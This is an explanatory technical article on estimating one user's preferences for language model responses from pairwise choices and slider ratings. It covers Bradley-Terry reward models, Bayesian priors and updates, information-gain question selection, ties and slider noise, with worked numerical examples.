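# Learning one user's preferences for language model responses from pairwise choices and sliders

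## What the user is asked and what the system estimates

Companies that offer large language models as assistants train them partly on human judgments of their responses, usually pooled from many people. Preference learning for a single user relies on one person's judgments instead. The system asks that person a few questions about responses, estimates from the answers what they like, and changes what the model writes for them. Most of the research concerns style, such as length, tone or the use of examples, but some also covers content, such as whether a user wants cheap or expensive restaurants.

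Suppose a student asks a tutoring program why the area of a circle is πr². The program shows two answers side by side. One is a short proof, and the other cuts a circle of radius 3 into wedges and arranges them into a near-rectangle. The student picks the second answer. A slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" then appears under it, and the student drags it about four fifths of the way toward "Perfect". When the student next asks about the volume of a cone, the program starts its answer with a cone that has specific measurements.

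*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) presents a benchmark built around almost the same session, without the slider. Its tutor has six teaching styles, including a rigorous prover, a Socratic guide and a concise cheat-sheet. A session has 24 questions. For each question, the system picks two styles, shows the student both answers and records the student's choice, which it uses to pick the next pair. The students are language models playing written profiles, so the benchmark represents the procedure well but is a much weaker guide to how people behave.

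### Choices and three kinds of slider

In a pairwise choice, the user sees two responses to one prompt, A and B, and picks the one they prefer. This is quick and easy to understand, but it yields at most one bit of information, and a user who slightly prefers A gives the same answer as a user who strongly dislikes B.

With a rating slider, the user judges one response at a time. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk with 21 language models and place each response on a line from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the position as a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that people would not anchor on it. The researchers wanted ratings because they show intensity and can be converted into a ranking, whereas a ranking can't be converted back into ratings. They acknowledged that rating takes more thought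 than choosing, which adds noise, and that different people may mean different things by the same score.

A difference slider sits between two responses, and the user moves it toward the better one, going further when the difference is larger. The idea comes from robotics. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) showed people two ways a robot could carry out a task such as serving a drink. Moving the slider all the way toward one option counts as 1, all the way toward the other counts as −1, and leaving it in the middle means no preference. The method could also be applied to texts, but their evidence concerns robots.

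A control slider sets how strongly an attribute appears in the model's output. In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2026) gave users a slider that runs from −100 (budget) to 100 (luxury) and takes effect immediately. In their example, when a user asks where to eat dinner, the chatbot suggests Michelin-starred restaurants at 100 and casual chains at −100.

Rating sliders and control sliders can look identical on a screen, but they give the system different kinds of data. A rating is evidence about a preference. If a user gives 85 to a long, friendly response with three examples, the system still has to work out whether the user liked the length, the friendliness or the examples. A control setting is an instruction, so when a user moves the slider to −40 to ask for cheaper suggestions, the system can simply comply. The user may have misjudged what −40 would produce,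 so reading the setting as evidence requires assuming that they tried several positions and stopped at the one they liked best.

Bo and colleagues built two interfaces for setting the strength used to generate responses. With the slider, the user decides the strength directly. With the other interface, the program estimates it from a handful of choices. The user sees two responses generated at different strengths and picks the better one, and the program shifts the strengths toward the preferred one for two or three rounds.

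### Reward, features and user weights

In most methods, the system estimates a reward from the user's answers and uses it to change the model. The reward is a number that represents how much the user values a response. Nobody observes it directly, and its units have no meaning outside the calculation.

A feature is a property of a response that the system can score, such as brevity. User weights are the numbers that say how much one person values each feature, with a negative weight for a feature the person dislikes. In the simplest form, the reward is a weighted sum:

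r(response) = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

Here φ₁ to φₙ are the feature scores of the response and w₁ to wₙ are the user's weights. Say the features are "contains a worked example", "brevity" and "formality", each scored from 0 to 1, and the student's weights are 2, 0.5 and −1. The wedge explanation scores 1, 0 and 0, so its reward is 2. The short proof scores 0, 1 and 0.5, so its reward is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

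Wilde and colleagues assume that an expert supplies the features. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, train a neural network to find them in the choices of many users. They asked GPT-4 to name the features the network had found, and the labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness". Puech and colleagues use seven features, one for each teaching style and one that scores how well a style suits the question. That last feature lets the preferred style change from question to question while the student's weights stay the same. For example, the same student may want a proof for a definition and numbered steps for a computation.

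A weighted sum is still a strong assumption. If someone likes detail up to a point and then finds it tiresome, no single weight for "detail" describes their preference. The method can represent that person only if one of the features already measures something like the right amount of detail.

### From rewards to choices

The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, links rewards to choices:

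P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

In the example, the gap r(A) − r(B) is 2. Since exp(−2) is about 0.135, the student picks the wedge explanation over the proof with probability 1/1.135, or about 88%. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 4 gives 98%. The gap equals the log-odds of choosing A. The system estimates the weights by looking for values that would have made the user's actual choices likely.

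The formula uses only the gap between the two rewards, so adding 10 to both changes nothing, and choices alone cannot reveal whether a user finds both responses excellent or both poor. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) note in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* that comparisons also carry no information about the scale of the rewards, and that the estimated scale can differ greatly from one user to the next. Someone with strong tastes who clicks carelessly can produce the same record as someone with mild tastes who clicks carefully. Puech and colleagues deal with this by multiplying the gap by a number for how reliably people choose, which they assume is known and equal for all users, but a working product doesn't have this number.

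The model also assumes that one set of weights lies behind all the user's answers, and that inconsistencies arise because the user sometimes picks the lower-reward response at random. If the user's taste shifts halfway through the session, or if the user tends to click whichever response is on the left, the model will either treat this as noise or wrongly count it as a preference. Much of the later evidence bears on whether people have the stable preferences that the formula requires.

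### Training on everyone's choices at once

Standard preference training, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses the same formula but leaves out the user. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which developers collect comparisons from many people, fit one reward model to the pooled judgments, and train the language model to score highly on it. Fitting the model means finding the reward function that makes all the recorded choices most likely, regardless of who made them. This is sensible if people share the same tastes and their choices differ only by noise.

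Pooling users' choices goes wrong when their preferences differ. Poddar and colleagues give the case of one group that prefers detailed responses and another that prefers concise ones. Suppose the student in the example has a classmate with the opposite taste, who picks the wedge explanation only 12% of the time. The wedge explanation then wins half of their pooled choices, so the fitted gap is 0. The reward model treats the two explanations as equally good, even though each student prefers one of them.

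When the groups are unequal, training can greatly amplify the majority's preference. If 70% of choices favour A, the fitted reward gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Developers then optimise the language model against that reward, usually with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model. The best model under this penalty has the original odds of A over B multiplied by (0.7/0.3) to the power 1/β. With β at 0.1 the multiplier is roughly 4,800, so a model that wrote A and B equally often before training would write A more than 99.9% of the time afterwards. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) argues more generally that RLHF vastly over-represents the majority when preferences conflict. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) notes that the pooled model fails a user with unusual tastes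 in formality, detail and communication style on all three at once.

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) includes one group of simulated raters who want responses of 20 to 35 words and another who want 60 to 90. A model that aimed for the middle would write about 50 words, which neither group wants.

The arithmetic of the two-group case is correct, but it doesn't show how often real users disagree this sharply, and it understates what pooled training can learn. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *PRISM-X* that people with different tastes also tend to ask different things, so a pooled model can learn which style goes with which kind of prompt. When 530 participants from the PRISM dataset returned to judge models trained on their own earlier ratings, individual tuning did only slightly better than pooled tuning.

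### Starting with no answers

A system faces a cold start when it has no feedback yet from the user. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who ask how best to treat lower back pain. A physical therapist wants anatomical detail and clinical protocols, while a patient with no medical background wants plain steps to follow, and neither is likely to say so without being asked. The problem also arises with long-standing users whenever a new task depends on preferences that haven't come up before, since someone may want rigour in mathematics but intuition in biology.

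Asking about everything would take too long. The tasks that Bose and colleagues used had 20 to 30 things a user might care about, and the average user cared about two to four of them. Fitting a separate reward model to each new user would also take too long, because it typically requires thousands of judgments, according to Shenfeld and colleagues. The usual solution is to use what is known about other people's preferences. If users who want detailed explanations often want worked examples as well, an answer about detail is also evidence about examples. The system starts with an estimate based on the pattern in the population and adjusts it as the new user answers. This helps most with users who resemble earlier ones, and a person with a rare combination of tastes has to give more answers before the estimate fits.

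### What "tuning" changes

Researchers say that they tune or personalise a model when they change quite different things:

- **The parameters.** These are the billions of numbers inside the model. Further training on preference data alters them for everyone who uses that copy. A separate copy for each person is possible in principle, but Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, consider it computationally infeasible at scale.
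- **A small user vector.** Kirk and colleagues trained one shared model for the PRISM-X experiment, together with a short block of numbers for each participant. The block takes up the space of ten tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and goes in front of whatever the participant types.
- **The decoding.** This is the step at which the model picks its next token. The system can score the candidates with the user's estimated reward and favour the ones that score well. *PAD* (2024) works this way, and a new user needs new weights but no new training.
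- **The prompt.** The system can add written instructions or a description of the user. Puech and colleagues only ever choose between six such texts.

Bo and colleagues' control slider fits none of these exactly, since it adds a vector to the model's internal state while the model is writing. The distinction matters when interpreting results, because a poor outcome may mean either that the system estimated the user's preferences wrongly or that it estimated them correctly but couldn't change the text enough.

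### Two ways to check the result

One way researchers check the estimate is to hold back some of a user's choices, estimate the weights from the rest, and count how often the response the user picked in the held-back choices has the higher estimated reward. Guessing would be right half the time. The user's consistency limits accuracy, because no estimate can reliably predict someone who answers the same question differently on another day.

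The other check is whether the user prefers the adapted answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this with 28 volunteers, who each compared 30 pairs of answers. Their system estimated each volunteer's preferences from the first 15 choices. In the last 15 pairs, one answer was GPT-4o's ordinary response and the other was a version adapted to the volunteer, who did not know that anything had changed. A user may prefer an adapted answer because it suits them, or because it is longer or better in a way that everybody likes. To tell which, researchers need to compare it with an answer from a model tuned on many users' pooled choices, or with an answer adapted to somebody else.

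Accuracy at predicting a user's choices is poor evidence that a method will work well when generating responses. Rezk and colleagues ranked personalisation methods by how well their reward models predicted choices, and then by how well those models told preferred from rejected responses when used to guide decoding. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of only 0.08 to 0.31, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In another test, models wrote titles for researchers' own abstracts, and methods whose prediction accuracy differed by 20 points produced titles of nearly the same quality. The test measured quality by overlap with the title the researcher had actually written, as a stand-in for asking the researcher. Even so, prediction accuracy alone doesn't show whether any user would notice a difference between methods.

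## Estimating one user's preferences from choices

Estimating one user's weights from pairwise choices is a case of logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from numbers. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the reward gap between two responses depends only on how their features differ. Let d be the feature scores of the first response minus those of the second. The gap is w·d, which means multiplying each weight by the matching difference and adding up the results. The Bradley-Terry model becomes

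P(first chosen over second) = σ(w·d), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

For the wedge explanation and the short proof, d is (1, −1, −0.5). With the student's weights of 2, 0.5 and −1, w·d is 2 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, the same gap as before.

Each choice therefore supplies one observation: a list of differences and an outcome y, which is +1 if the user picked the first response and −1 if they picked the second. The likelihood of a set of weights is the probability that a user with those weights would have made all the recorded choices:

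L(w) = σ(y₁ w·d₁) × σ(y₂ w·d₂) × … × σ(yₙ w·dₙ)

Multiplying the terms assumes that the answers are independent once the weights are fixed, so that a slip on one question doesn't make a slip on the next more likely. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the set of weights with the highest L(w). A computer finds it by adjusting the weights step by step, and choices that the current weights predict badly change them most. If the current weights give a choice a probability of 88%, its contribution to the adjustment is scaled by 0.12, compared with 0.88 if the user had made the opposite choice.

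### Why a few answers need a prior

With only a few answers, there may be no best set of weights. Suppose the features are brevity and formality. A user first picks a response that is briefer but less formal, with a difference of (1, −1), and then picks the more formal of two equally brief responses, with a difference of (0, 1). Weights of (2, 1) give each choice a gap of 1 and the two choices together a likelihood of 0.53. Weights of (20, 10) raise the likelihood to 0.9999, and scaling them up further always raises it. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) addresses a related failure in rankings, where too few comparisons link the items, and adds a penalty so that an estimate exists.

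The usual remedy for user weights is a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights by subtracting (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²) from the log-likelihood. With λ at 0.1, the two answers above give weights of about (2.15, 0.85). With λ at 1, they give (0.41, 0.07). Brevity has the larger weight in both estimates, but that weight is about five times as large with λ at 0.1 as with λ at 1. After two answers, the size of the estimate therefore depends mostly on the choice of λ.

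A prior does the same job more openly. It states how plausible each set of weights is before the user has answered anything, and a designer can base it on earlier users. Bayes' rule then combines it with the answers:

posterior(w) ∝ prior(w) × L(w)

The ridge estimate is the peak of this posterior when the prior is a normal distribution centred on zero with variance 1/λ. The full posterior also shows which other weights remain plausible.

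A prior makes the estimate steadier but not always more useful. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimated weights on 16 to 29 quality measures and used them as the proportions for blending specialised models. With up to 100 choices, the posterior mean varied less between samples of answers than the maximum-likelihood estimate. However, the language models playing the users often preferred the maximum-likelihood blend. On radiology summaries after 100 choices, the posterior-mean blend won only 28% of the comparisons with a clear winner. The prior favoured equal weights on average, so it may have understated strong preferences.

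### Updating after each answer

To illustrate the update, suppose only three kinds of user exist, each equally likely at first. User A cares only about brevity, user B only about formality, and user C equally about both. The new user makes the two choices described above.

| User | Weights (brevity, formality) | At first | Chance of first choice | After first choice | Chance of second choice | After second choice |
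|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| B | (0, 2) | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| C | (2, 2) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.45 |

For the first choice, the gaps are 2 for A, −2 for B and 0 for C, which give the chances in the fourth column. Multiplying each chance by one third and dividing by the total gives 0.59, 0.08 and 0.33. These become the prior for the second choice, where the gaps are 0, 2 and 2. A and C end with equal probabilities because each would have made one choice with a probability of 0.88 and the other with 0.50. Reversing the order of the answers would give the same result.

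The second choice made the system less certain because it counted against the leading candidate. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, where a fair coin toss has 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. Here, entropy starts at 1.58 bits, falls to 1.27 after the first choice and rises to 1.38 after the second. Choices reduce uncertainty on average, but a single choice can increase it.

If the system needs a single set of weights, it can use the average, as Shen and colleagues do. In this example, the average is (1.79, 1.11), which matches none of the three users. *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (Oh, Lee and Ok, 2024) instead uses the most probable weights and breaks ties at random.

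Oh and colleagues also object to the ordinary update. They require the weights to be non-negative and add up to 1, and they multiply the reward gap by a number that represents the user's reliability. They prove that if the update uses a fixed, finite reliability, the estimate may never converge on the true weights, however many random questions the user answers. Their update does not use the size of the gap. It multiplies the probability of every set of weights that agrees with the answer by 1 − γ, and of every set that disagrees by γ. With γ at 0.1, the first choice would multiply A's probability by 0.9 and B's by 0.1. If γ were 0, a single mistaken choice could permanently rule out the true weights.

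Shen and colleagues prove that the ordinary update converges if the system estimates the user's reliability along with the weights, the pairs vary enough, and the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. The two proofs together suggest that the problem comes from assuming the wrong reliability rather than from Bayes' rule.

### Choosing the next question

After two answers, users A and C are equally likely. They differ only in how much they value formality, so the next pair has to differ in formality to tell them apart. If it differed only in brevity, both would pick the briefer response 88% of the time.

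| Difference (brevity, formality) | A picks first | B picks first | C picks first | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0): identical responses | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| (1, 0): briefer, equally formal | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.06 bits |
| (0, 1): equally brief, more formal | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.13 bits |
| (1, −1): briefer, less formal | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.21 bits |

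The last two pairs separate A from C equally well, but the trade-off between brevity and formality is the better question because it also tests for B. The probabilities of A, B and C become 0.63, 0.02 and 0.35 if the user picks the briefer response, and 0.14, 0.25 and 0.60 if the user picks the more formal one.

The last column is the amount by which the system expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the user. The system can't know the answer in advance, so it averages over both possible answers according to how likely it thinks each one is. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, rewrite this quantity as a difference:

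expected information gain = H(answer) − average over possible users of H(answer given the user)

H stands for entropy. The first term is the uncertainty about what the user will pick, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if the user's weights were known. For the trade-off question, the terms are 0.95 and 0.74 bits. For identical responses both are 1 bit, so the system learns nothing from the answer even though it can't predict it better than chance. A good question is therefore one that the user can answer easily but whose answer is hard to predict without knowing the weights.

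Bıyık and colleagues illustrate this with a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, between 0 and 10 metres per second. Splitting the range in half means asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1, which nobody can tell apart. Volume removal, an older selection method, picks the question whose answer is expected to rule out the most candidate weights, and it even gives its highest score to a pair of identical options. In their user study, 15 people judged simulated driving and throwing tasks and 12 judged a physical robot. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks, and in the two simulated tasks they preferred the behaviour learned from those questions.

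The formula depends on assumptions about how users make mistakes. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) points out that if the noise is the same size for every pair, pairs that are far apart look most informative. Other noise assumptions favour other pairs. Oh and colleagues choose the pair for which the two possible answers are closest to equally likely under their own update. The answer halves the remaining possibilities if the user answers reliably, but a real user may find the two responses nearly equal.

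Most systems choose one question at a time, but *GUIDE* (2026) can also look ahead and ask a question because it makes a more informative follow-up possible. Bıyık and colleagues add a stopping rule, which subtracts a penalty from each question's information gain and ends the session when no question's gain exceeds its penalty. With a penalty of 0.25 bits per question, the session in the example ends after one answer, because none of the four questions in the table would then provide more than about 0.20 bits. The designer has to set the penalty by deciding how many bits would justify a minute of the user's time.

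Choosing pairs carefully helps more for some preferences than for others. In *20 Questions*, Ryan simulated users with fixed rules and tested how well a reward model predicted their choices. After five answers from a user who wanted short responses, the model's accuracy was 80% with random pairs, 86% with pairs chosen by volume removal and 87% with pairs chosen by information gain. For a user who liked adjectives, the figures were 46%, 53% and 56%. Both methods beat random selection, but the gap between them was small, and volume removal did better in some tests.

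### From features to a worded question

A system for language needs features and readable questions as well as a formula. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, published in March 2024, built one called OPEN. It learns which news articles a person wants to read. GPT-4 handles the language, and a Bayesian model keeps track of the weights:

1. **Features.** GPT-4 receives a description of the task and lists ten features, such as whether an article discusses science. It also ranks them by importance.
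2. **Prior.** Every weight starts with a normal distribution centred on zero. Features that GPT-4 ranked higher get a wider distribution, because the researchers expected people to differ more on them. The program then draws many complete sets of weights, which serve as imaginary users.
3. **Pair choice.** Each option in a question is an article with exactly two of the ten features. That allows 45 options and 990 different pairs. The program calculates the expected information gain of the pairs and picks the highest.
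4. **Wording.** GPT-4 turns the winning pair into a question and writes an example article for each option.
5. **Update.** When the person answers, the program reweights each imaginary user by the probability that they would have given that answer. It fits a normal distribution to the reweighted set and draws new imaginary users from it.
6. **Prediction.** For two real articles, GPT-4 scores the ten features and the program predicts which article the person will pick, averaging over the imaginary users.

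Steps 2 and 5 form a particle filter. The three-user example is a particle filter with three particles, except that it never draws new ones. Without new draws, a few particles would soon hold almost all the probability, and the program could no longer test weights between theirs.

Handa and colleagues recruited about 40 people for each version of the system. Participants answered questions for five minutes and then chose one article from each of 15 pairs of *New York Times* articles, shown as a headline and opening. Each method's score was its gain in prediction accuracy since the start, added up over the session, so learning early raised the score.

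OPEN had the best score. Its questions led to better predictions than pairwise questions that GPT-4 wrote without the calculation. Given the same answers to OPEN's questions, the Bayesian model also predicted choices better than GPT-4 did. Results were significantly worse when participants had to read the feature lists themselves instead of a worded question. Participants also ranked the features directly, but their rankings predicted their choices less well than the learned weights did.

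GPT-4's predictions were much better with free-form answers than with pairwise choices, although still worse than the full OPEN system's. The Bayesian model couldn't use free-form answers, so the study doesn't show that choices are more informative. The comparison with GPT-4's predictions may be out of date, since much stronger models exist in 2026.

Oh and colleagues criticise OPEN because its questions cover only whether a feature is present, which may miss finer differences. Their system picks from real pairs of responses with graded scores. *GUIDE* divides the work as OPEN does, but it compares several types of question by information gain and puts only the best one into words. It also includes questions about rules, because a weighted sum can't express a preference such as "formal, but only in emails".

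### What choices cannot identify

**The zero point.** Choices show only the differences between rewards, so they don't determine the zero point, which can differ for each prompt. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (Wu, 2022) explains that statisticians therefore add a constraint, for example on the sum of the scores. This makes the estimate unique, but a reward of 0 still doesn't mean "acceptable". *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that the same problem affects groups of texts that nobody compares with each other. If a user only compares poems with poems and emails with emails, their choices don't show how a good poem ranks against a good email.

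**The size of the weights.** Strong preferences and careful choosing can produce the same choices, so Shen and colleagues fix the size of the weights by convention. They divide the weights by a number τ that represents how randomly the user chooses, and require the weights to add up to 1. In the three-user example, A then has weights (1, 0) and a τ of 0.5, while C has weights (0.5, 0.5) and a τ of 0.25. C now appears half as noisy as A, although the example gave both the same noise and made C care about more things. This doesn't affect how the system ranks responses for one user, but it matters when the system weighs a user's reward against something else, such as another person's reward or the penalty for moving away from the original model.

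**Features that never differ.** If every pair is equally formal, the formality difference is always 0 and the choices give no direct evidence about its weight. Choices also can't separate the weights of two features that always change together. If the briefer response is always less formal by the same amount, we can learn only the brevity weight minus the formality weight, so C, whose two weights are equal, answers exactly like someone who cares about neither.

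OPEN has a limitation of this kind. Each option always contains two features, so raising all ten weights by the same amount changes no answer. Real articles may contain different numbers of features, and for those OPEN has to rely on its prior.

More questions help only if they test new combinations. Shen and colleagues' 29 weights can vary in 28 independent directions, because they must add up to 1, and ten choices give direct evidence about at most ten of those directions. In a simulation that matched their assumptions, 90% intervals for the scaled weights contained the true value 89% of the time after ten choices, but intervals based on the prior alone had about the same coverage and width, so the choices had added little precision. Even so, ten choices were enough for their simulated users to prefer the personalised blend to an equal one, so a system can apparently improve its output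 before it knows the individual weights well.

One choice doesn't show how strongly a user prefers a response, meaning how large the gap in value is between the two responses. Repeating the question would, because the user would pick the better response 52% of the time at a gap of 0.1 and 98% at a gap of 4. But this takes many repetitions, and people may remember their earlier answer. The system instead infers strength from different pairs that share features. If a user keeps picking the briefer response even when it is much less formal, the brevity weight must be large. This works only if the features are right and the user's mistakes follow the assumed formula. If the user never makes mistakes, the answers show which gaps are positive but not how the probability of a choice depends on the size of the gap.

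**Reward, attention and habit.** *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that for any assumed rewards and levels of attention, some set of default tendencies explains a user's choice probabilities perfectly. For example, a user who picks one response 88% of the time may value it more, with a reward gap of 2, or may value both responses equally and lean toward that one by default. More data of the same kind can't show which explanation is right, and a prior only selects one without testing it.

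The proof allows the defaults to differ freely from pair to pair, so a designer can make progress by ruling some out. For instance, placing the responses randomly on the screen can separate a liking for a response from a habit of clicking on the left. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robotics paper, gives each feature an attention number for each question and tries to direct what the person looks at. Setting a number to 0 removes that feature from the update, so the system doesn't treat inattention as indifference.

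### Ties

The plain Bradley-Terry model has no place for "about equal". A user who sees no difference has to pick at random, and the system records the result as a preference. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, describe two older extensions that add a third answer. The Rao-Kupper model assumes that people can't perceive a gap below some threshold α:

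P(first wins) = σ(gap − α)
P(second wins) = σ(−gap − α)
P(tie) = whatever remains

The Davidson model instead makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning. This keeps the Bradley-Terry odds of one response against the other. If two equally good responses tie half the time, then at a gap of 2 the Rao-Kupper model gives 71% wins, 25% ties and 4% losses, and the Davidson model gives 53%, 39% and 7%.

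Ties provide information that forced choices lose. In the three-user example, if the user answers "about equal" to the first question, C becomes the most likely candidate. Under the Rao-Kupper model with the same threshold, the chance of a tie is 25% for A, 25% for B and 50% for C, so the posterior probabilities become 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. Either forced answer would have left C at 0.33.

Bıyık and colleagues use the Rao-Kupper formula to model their "About Equal" button, which reduced the number of wrong answers in simulations. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) reports that choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning than choosing them by volume removal, with or without the button. The formula's threshold also has to be estimated for each person, since some people will press the button far more readily than others.

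Developers of general-purpose models often discard near-ties. Chen and colleagues tested the alternatives on translation and summarisation, treating pairs with almost equal automatic scores as ties. Training on these pairs as ordinary wins made the models worse, but using either tie model avoided this. Labelling a tie as a win does harm because it pushes apart two rewards that should be close together. This reason applies to one person's taste as well, although the experiments concern general quality.

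### Choices that go in a circle

Rewards put responses in a single order, so if X has a higher reward than Y, and Y has a higher reward than Z, then X has a higher reward than Z. A user who usually picks X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X has intransitive preferences, which no set of rewards can reproduce. This could happen if the user focuses on different features in different pairs, for example tone when comparing X with Y but length when comparing Z with X.

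A single circle is weak evidence of intransitivity. If a user values three responses equally and picks at random, their three choices form a circle a quarter of the time, so showing that the preferences themselves are circular requires repeated questions. A change in preferred style from one prompt to another is not a circle either.

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) study choices that don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. They prove that, with enough data, the estimate approaches the Bradley-Terry model whose predicted probabilities are closest to the real ones, with more weight on pairs that come up more often. They don't measure how often people's preferences are circular.

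Suppose a user picks X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, each 80% of the time. If the system asks about all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives the responses equal rewards and predicts 50% for every pair, as if this user with strong preferences had none. If the system asks only about X against Y and Y against Z, the model fits both answers perfectly but predicts that the user will pick X over Z 94% of the time, when the real figure is 20%. Question selection can make this worse if it favors pairs whose outcome is uncertain under the model, because the system is then unlikely to ask about X against Z.

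## What slider answers add to choices

After two choices, the system in the example can't tell user A, who cares only about brevity, from user C, who cares equally about brevity and formality. Suppose it now shows two equally brief responses, the first more formal than the second, so the difference in (brevity, formality) is (0, 1). The reward gap is 0 for A and 2 for C. If the user can only choose one, picking the more formal response favours C over A by only 1.8 to 1. With a difference slider, A should leave the handle near the middle and C should drag it well toward the more formal response. How far the handle moves is extra evidence about which user it is, provided the system knows how far this user drags a slider for a gap of 2.

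### A model of the difference slider

Wilde and colleagues model an answer in two steps:

position = reward gap / range, cut off at 1 and −1
reading = position + noise, rounded to the nearest step on the slider

Each user has their own range, which is the reward gap at which they drag the slider all the way to one end. Any larger gap gives the same position. The model sets the range to a fraction of the largest gap that any two available options could produce for that user. If the available responses cover every mix of brevity and formality, the largest gap is 2 for A and 4 for C. C's range is then 4 if C saves the ends of the slider for the most extreme pairs, and 2 if C goes to the end at half that gap. The noise follows a normal distribution centred on zero. A slider with steps of 0.1 has 21 positions, and one with steps of 1 has three, like a pairwise choice with an "about equal" button.

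Suppose all three users have a range of 2, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.35, and the user leaves the slider at 0.1. A's expected position is 0 and C's is 1, so the reading is 0.1 from A's and 0.9 from C's. The reading is about 26 times as likely from A as from C, since exp((0.9² − 0.1²) / (2 × 0.35²)) ≈ 26. This one answer raises A's probability from 45% to 95%.

If C's range is 4 instead, C's expected position is 0.5, only 0.4 from the reading, and the same answer favours A by just 1.8 to 1. C's preferences haven't changed, but C's answers are spread half as widely. A system that assumes the wrong range can therefore assign one user a probability near 1 on evidence that barely distinguishes the two.

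The noise matters as much as the range. Wilde and colleagues chose 0.35 from 20 noise levels in a pilot with three people, because the weights learned with it best predicted ten held-out slider answers. They acknowledge that such a high value may mean the model is inaccurate. Yet in the example, 0.35 describes a much steadier user than the Bradley-Terry model does. With a gap of 2, C would put the slider on the wrong side of the middle only 0.2% of the time but make the wrong choice 12% of the time. Raising the slider noise to 0.85 makes the two error rates equal, and the reading of 0.1 then favours A by only 1.7 to 1, even with a range of 2. The expected information gain of the slider question falls from about 0.7 bits to about 0.2, compared with 0.13 for a choice on the same pair, so most of the slider's apparent advantage on this pair came from assuming a steadier user.

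### Equations instead of inequalities

The benefit of the slider is easiest to see with a user who never makes mistakes. If this user picks the briefer but less formal response, with a difference of (1, −1), the system learns that the brevity weight is at least as large as the formality weight, which rules out half of all possible weights. A slider reading between the two ends gives an equation. With a range of 2, a reading of 0.5 on the same pair means that the brevity weight is 1 larger than the formality weight. If the user then gives a reading of 0.25 on the pair with difference (0, 1), the formality weight is 0.5 and the brevity weight is 1.5. Two slider answers are enough to determine both weights here, while two choices would leave infinitely many possibilities. A reading at the end of the slider still gives an inequality, but a stricter one, because the gap is at least 2 rather than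 at least 0.

Wilde and colleagues show that, for the same questions, the worst estimate a system could pick after slider answers is no worse than the worst it could pick after choices. This is because any weights that fit a slider answer also fit the matching choice, so slider answers leave the same set of candidate weights or a smaller one within it.

This result holds only without noise because the proof depends on ruling weights out. With normally distributed noise, any slider reading is possible under any weights, so no reading can rule any out. Readings only make weights more or less probable, and an unlucky one can make bad weights look good. For example, if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.35, a user whose true position is 0.2 gives a reading on the wrong side of the middle 28% of the time.

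Even a perfectly consistent user can give a slider answer whose equation their true weights don't satisfy. Suppose someone exaggerates small differences by putting the slider at the square root of the position that the model predicts. With a range of 2, a gap of 0.5 should give a position of 0.25, but this person drags the slider to 0.5, so the system infers a gap of 1. The true weights don't satisfy that equation, but they still satisfy the inequality from the matching choice, because the inequality depends only on the direction of the drag, which was right.

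Other noise models can limit the harm from one careless drag of the slider. Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*, extend the Bradley-Terry model to comparisons with continuous values. With a normal prior on the scores, they prove that a stronger answer in favour of a response always raises its score, and that one new answer can shift the estimates only by a limited amount. This doesn't protect against a habit that affects every answer.

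### Estimating scale use along with the weights

Wilde and colleagues solve this by starting with a prior over both the weights and how each person uses the slider, and updating both after every answer. If a range of 2 and a range of 4 are equally likely for A and for C, the reading of 0.1 on the formality pair favours A by 3.4 to 1.

A different question can help the system estimate the range. A and C both have a gap of 2 on a pair that differs only in brevity, so their answers depend only on the range and the noise. If the user drags the slider all the way toward the briefer response, a range of 2 becomes more likely, and the two slider answers together favour A by about 8.7 to 1. The brevity answer can't distinguish A from C on its own, but its information about the range helps the system interpret the formality answer.

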